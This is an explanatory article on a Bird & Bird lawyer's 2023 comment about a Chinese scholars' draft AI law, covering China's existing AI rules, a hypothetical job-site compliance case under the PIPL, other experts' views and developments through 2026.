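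## Bird & Bird and China's rules on AI, from 2023

By August 2023 Dorwart had left the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) for the law firm Bird & Bird, where he was an associate in the Privacy & Data Protection Group in London. According to his profile on the firm's website, he answers questions about new technology laws, drafts privacy policies, reviews commercial agreements, checks whether clients comply with the GDPR and helps them send data across borders. He has advised companies in telecommunications, e-commerce, financial services and digital technology. He also follows data protection laws around the world, including in Asia and North America, so China seems to be only part of his work.

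It is unclear whether he was still at the firm in late 2026. Chambers's directory of lawyers listed him in the firm's UK data protection team in January 2026, and The Legal 500 still carried his profile in May. But such pages can go out of date. DigiChina's biography of him, for example, still places him at FPF.

His main signed work on AI is a short comment from August 2023 on a proposed AI law for China. No later work under his name has been found.

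### The AI rules already in force

China had no general AI law when Dorwart wrote, but it had three sets of binding rules on particular technologies. The table gives the date each set took effect, mostly from Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence*, and an example of how it affects personal data. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese term for software that generates or alters media, such as a face-swapping app.

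| Rules on | In force since | Example of a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 1 March 2022 | Let users choose or remove the personal tags that determine what they see |
| Deep synthesis | 10 January 2023 | Obtain separate consent, in some cases, before editing someone's face or voice |
| Generative AI | 15 August 2023 | Obtain consent, where the law requires it, for personal data in training material |

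The examples come from Bird & Bird's *AI Governance in China* (2024), which also explains how the rules came about. At first the government left companies to regulate themselves. From 2020 officials worked with industry on voluntary technical standards, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued binding rules only after that, partly because legislators wanted to finish the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) and the Data Security Law first. It is not known whether Dorwart contributed to the article.

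The firm found that the AI rules essentially restate the PIPL's data protection requirements. A company that trains a chatbot on personal information needs a lawful ground under either set of rules. The new requirements mainly concern algorithms. Companies must file information about certain algorithms with the CAC and make sure the algorithms do not discriminate. Generative AI services also need a security assessment.

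### The scholars' draft

In May 2023 the State Council announced that it would work towards a general AI law. That August a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, published a model law. Zhou Hui, deputy director of the academy's research office on internet and information law, led the team. Beijing Normal University's *China Released the First "Demonstration Artificial Intelligence Law 1.0 (Expert Draft)"* dates the release to 16 August and lists seven chapters, which range from support for the industry to developers' duties and legal liability.

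The scholars' draft AI Law had no official force. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, arranged the English version for DigiChina's *Translation* (2023). Dorwart knew the text well because he contributed to that version.

The draft's main tool is a "negative list". A company would need a government permit before developing or releasing anything on the list, but would only have to register with the authorities for everything else. The lists that free trade zones now use for data exports work in a similar way. The draft also proposes a National AI Office to coordinate the regulators. The draft doesn't explain how officials would draw up the negative list, so it is unclear whether the permit system would affect a handful of companies or most of the industry.

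On 23 August 2023, DigiChina published *Forum: Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, with comments by Dorwart and four other specialists. Graham Webster, the editor, warned in the introduction that such drafts have an uncertain future. Scholars at the same academy had written the privacy bill of 2005, little of which is visible in the PIPL.

### What Dorwart argued

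Dorwart asked how an AI law would fit with the rules that companies already had to follow, in China and elsewhere. Part of his answer was that the draft often relies on existing regulations and technical standards, such as the official guidance on labelling training data. The rules on specific technologies would remain, and the new law would add a risk-based system. Some services would need a licence and closer screening before launch, but the draft has no list of banned applications.

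He also thought that companies could meet several of the new duties through their existing privacy programmes. For example, they could explain an AI product in their privacy policy and cover AI risks in the same impact assessment as privacy risks. They could also keep training logs with their records of data processing, and appoint people to oversee both data protection and AI ethics.

Other duties would be harder to combine. The draft divides organisations and people into AI researchers, developers, providers and users, much as the European Union's AI Act does. The PIPL instead separates the handler from an "entrusted" processor that works on its behalf. Dorwart expected the mismatch to raise new questions about liability in commercial contracts. He also warned that overlapping filings and security assessments would make it harder for an international company to run a single compliance programme.

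### A job site under both sets of rules

His comment is only a few paragraphs long and gives no example, but a hypothetical one shows the problem. Suppose a British company owns a job site in Shanghai. The site recommends vacancies to job seekers, and its chatbot helps them write cover letters. Software from a developer in Hangzhou ranks applicants for employers. Each year the site sends the data of 150,000 applicants to London for analysis.

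Existing law already imposed several duties on the site in August 2023. Under the PIPL, it needed a lawful ground for using the applicants' data and had to assess the risks of ranking applicants by software. The algorithm rules covered its vacancy recommendations, and the generative AI rules covered its chatbot and required a security assessment. The transfer to London needed a separate security assessment because it involved more than 100,000 people.

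The scholars' draft would also have required a permit for software that ranks job applicants if the negative list included it, or another registration if not. If a permit was required, the site would have faced three official checks, on its exports, its chatbot and its ranking software. Much of the paperwork would have described the same data and security measures, but the site could not have assumed that one approval would count towards another.

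Liability is harder to assign. If the software marks down women and a rejected applicant complains, she can hold the site responsible under the PIPL for how it used her data, because the site is the handler. The developer is probably an entrusted processor, which has to follow the site's instructions. Under the draft, the developer would have its own duties because it built the model, while the site would be the provider. A standard data processing contract would cover how the developer handles the applications but might not cover how it trained the model. The two companies would need to agree who tests the software for bias, who explains the result to the applicant and who pays if she wins.

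If the developer kept the applications to train its next product, it would be using them for its own purposes and would probably become a handler itself, though its role under the draft would stay the same.

### Article 24 and automated decisions

The rejected applicant could also invoke Article 24 of the PIPL, which covers automated decision-making. Losing the chance of a job may well affect her interests seriously enough to entitle her to an explanation. Her right to refuse a decision made by software alone is harder to rely on, because the site could argue that an employer read the ranking and made the final choice.

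Article 24 also covers companies that use software to target people with advertisements or other messages. They must offer people a version that ignores their personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse.

Dorwart mentioned the PIPL's provisions on automated decisions as an example of the overlap, since protecting people from harmful automated decisions is also a stated aim of Chinese AI policy. He added that, to his knowledge, nobody had enforced them. He did not explain why this mattered, but a likely reason is that companies had no enforcement decisions from which to learn what regulators would accept as a fair result or an adequate explanation. A second law on the same subject would have made this even harder to predict.

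The remark is credible but limited. The PIPL was less than two years old, and as Dorwart had written at FPF, Chinese regulators often put pressure on companies before announcing any formal action. Yet according to the firm's article on AI governance, more and more people in China were objecting to software that charged them unfair prices online, a practice Article 24 also prohibits.

It is less clear how much has changed since 2023. China Briefing's *AI in China HR* (2026) warns employers that they remain legally liable when they use AI in hiring and payroll. That warning gives employers such as the job site's customers a reason to check what the software does, but it does not show that a regulator or court has applied Article 24 to them.

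### What the other contributors saw in the draft

Dorwart wrote about the draft as a lawyer whose clients would have to comply with it. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI was more interested in how it might address the most advanced AI systems. The draft has stricter rules for "foundation models", which are trained on large amounts of data and adaptable to many uses. An independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, would publish a yearly report on each developer's social responsibility. Other articles require human control of AI, even when a system operates autonomously. Zhou saw this as a sign that Chinese and foreign experts were beginning to agree about frontier risks, the dangers of increasingly capable models.

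The concern has since reached national policy. China's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 is the first to include AI safety, according to aisafetychina's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). Dorwart's short comment on compliance understandably omits the draft's discussion of frontier risks, though that part would matter greatly to the companies building the largest models.

Mingli Shi, who had questioned the CAC's authority in the Didi case, wrote about regulators competing for power over the same thing, a situation known in Chinese as "nine dragons governing water". Privacy enforcement already had this problem, although the PIPL had made the CAC responsible for coordinating it. Shi argued that a National AI Office would need its own powers to investigate and punish companies, and that existing agencies would have to give up some of theirs. Dorwart raised the same issue more briefly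 when he asked how the CAC and China's new data bureau would share oversight. Shi's argument is also relevant to Dorwart's worry about duplicate filings, because an office without real powers could become another agency that companies have to file with.

Qiheng Chen viewed the division of roles more favourably than Dorwart did. The generative AI rules treat everyone who offers a service as a "provider", whether they built the model or only adapted it. Under the draft, the original developer would have to help the companies that use its model, for instance by explaining how the algorithm works. It could not avoid this duty by contract or by claiming the information as a business secret.

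Chen's rule would help the job site get answers from the developer in Hangzhou, which the PIPL alone might not do. As Dorwart warned, the two companies would still have to reconcile the draft's roles with the PIPL's. That extra work seems worthwhile, since lawyers can rewrite a contract more easily than the site can explain a model it did not build.

Chen mainly criticized the draft for making no separate provision for open-source models, whose developers let others use and adapt them freely. Some of these developers are researchers who lack the resources for continuous compliance work. Heavy obligations could drive them out and leave the market to large companies with closed models.

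The fifth contributor, the writer Johanna Costigan, approved of the draft's emphasis on transparency and present problems. She cited Wang Jun, one of its drafters, who argued that clear duties are good for business because distrust was holding the AI industry back. Dorwart's examples suggest, however, that duties can be clear individually but unclear in combination.

### No general AI law by November 2026

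Dorwart ended his comment by predicting "greater clarity in the near future". On a general AI law, he was too optimistic. The Chinese news outlet Caixin reported on 4 November 2026 that China still had none.

The plan seemed to fade for a time, and Chambers described a shift from a separate AI law towards promoting AI within the existing legal system. It came back in March 2026, when the chairman of the legislature's standing committee promised to step up research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). In May the State Council went further, saying in its annual legislative plan that it would accelerate "comprehensive legislation", in a translation by the National Law Review. On 3 November an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, repeated the promise and added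 that more rules on data, computing power, algorithms and particular uses of AI would follow.

Phoebe Zhang (2026), in *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify its laws*, reported that the growing number of AI-related court cases had strengthened demands for a general framework. The Supreme People's Court has put rules for judging AI cases on its agenda, according to MLex's *China's justice ministry, top court step up AI legislative push* (2026).

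Scholars have kept writing drafts of an AI law in the meantime. One from March 2024, which CSET translated as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, sets out when a developer, provider or user is liable for the misuse of AI, which is close to the question Dorwart had raised about contracts. Bird & Bird counted three expert drafts by March 2025 and told clients that they had "only academic value". Another, from Zhejiang University, came out in October 2026.

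Companies instead got more of the targeted rule-making that Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls a "small-incision" approach. In 2025 the government issued measures on labelling AI-generated content and published draft rules on AI ethics, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 with a general clause on AI. The clause says that the government will improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight, according to the law firm DLA Piper. Because it describes what the government will do, it matters less to most companies than the detailed rules that may follow from it.

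DLA Piper describes draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally, such as digital companions. Providers would have to warn users against excessive use and step in if they showed signs of addiction.

Under the relaxed export rules of March 2024, the job site no longer needs a security assessment to send its data to London, provided none of it is sensitive. But it probably has to label the cover letters that its chatbot writes, and if it gave the chatbot the personality of a sympathetic career coach, it would also have to consider the rules on human-like AI. Dorwart's warning about duplicate filings and assessments has therefore proved more accurate than his forecast, even though the draft that prompted it never became law. His point about liability is untested in the form he gave it, because no Chinese statute has yet adopted the draft's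 division between developers, providers and users.
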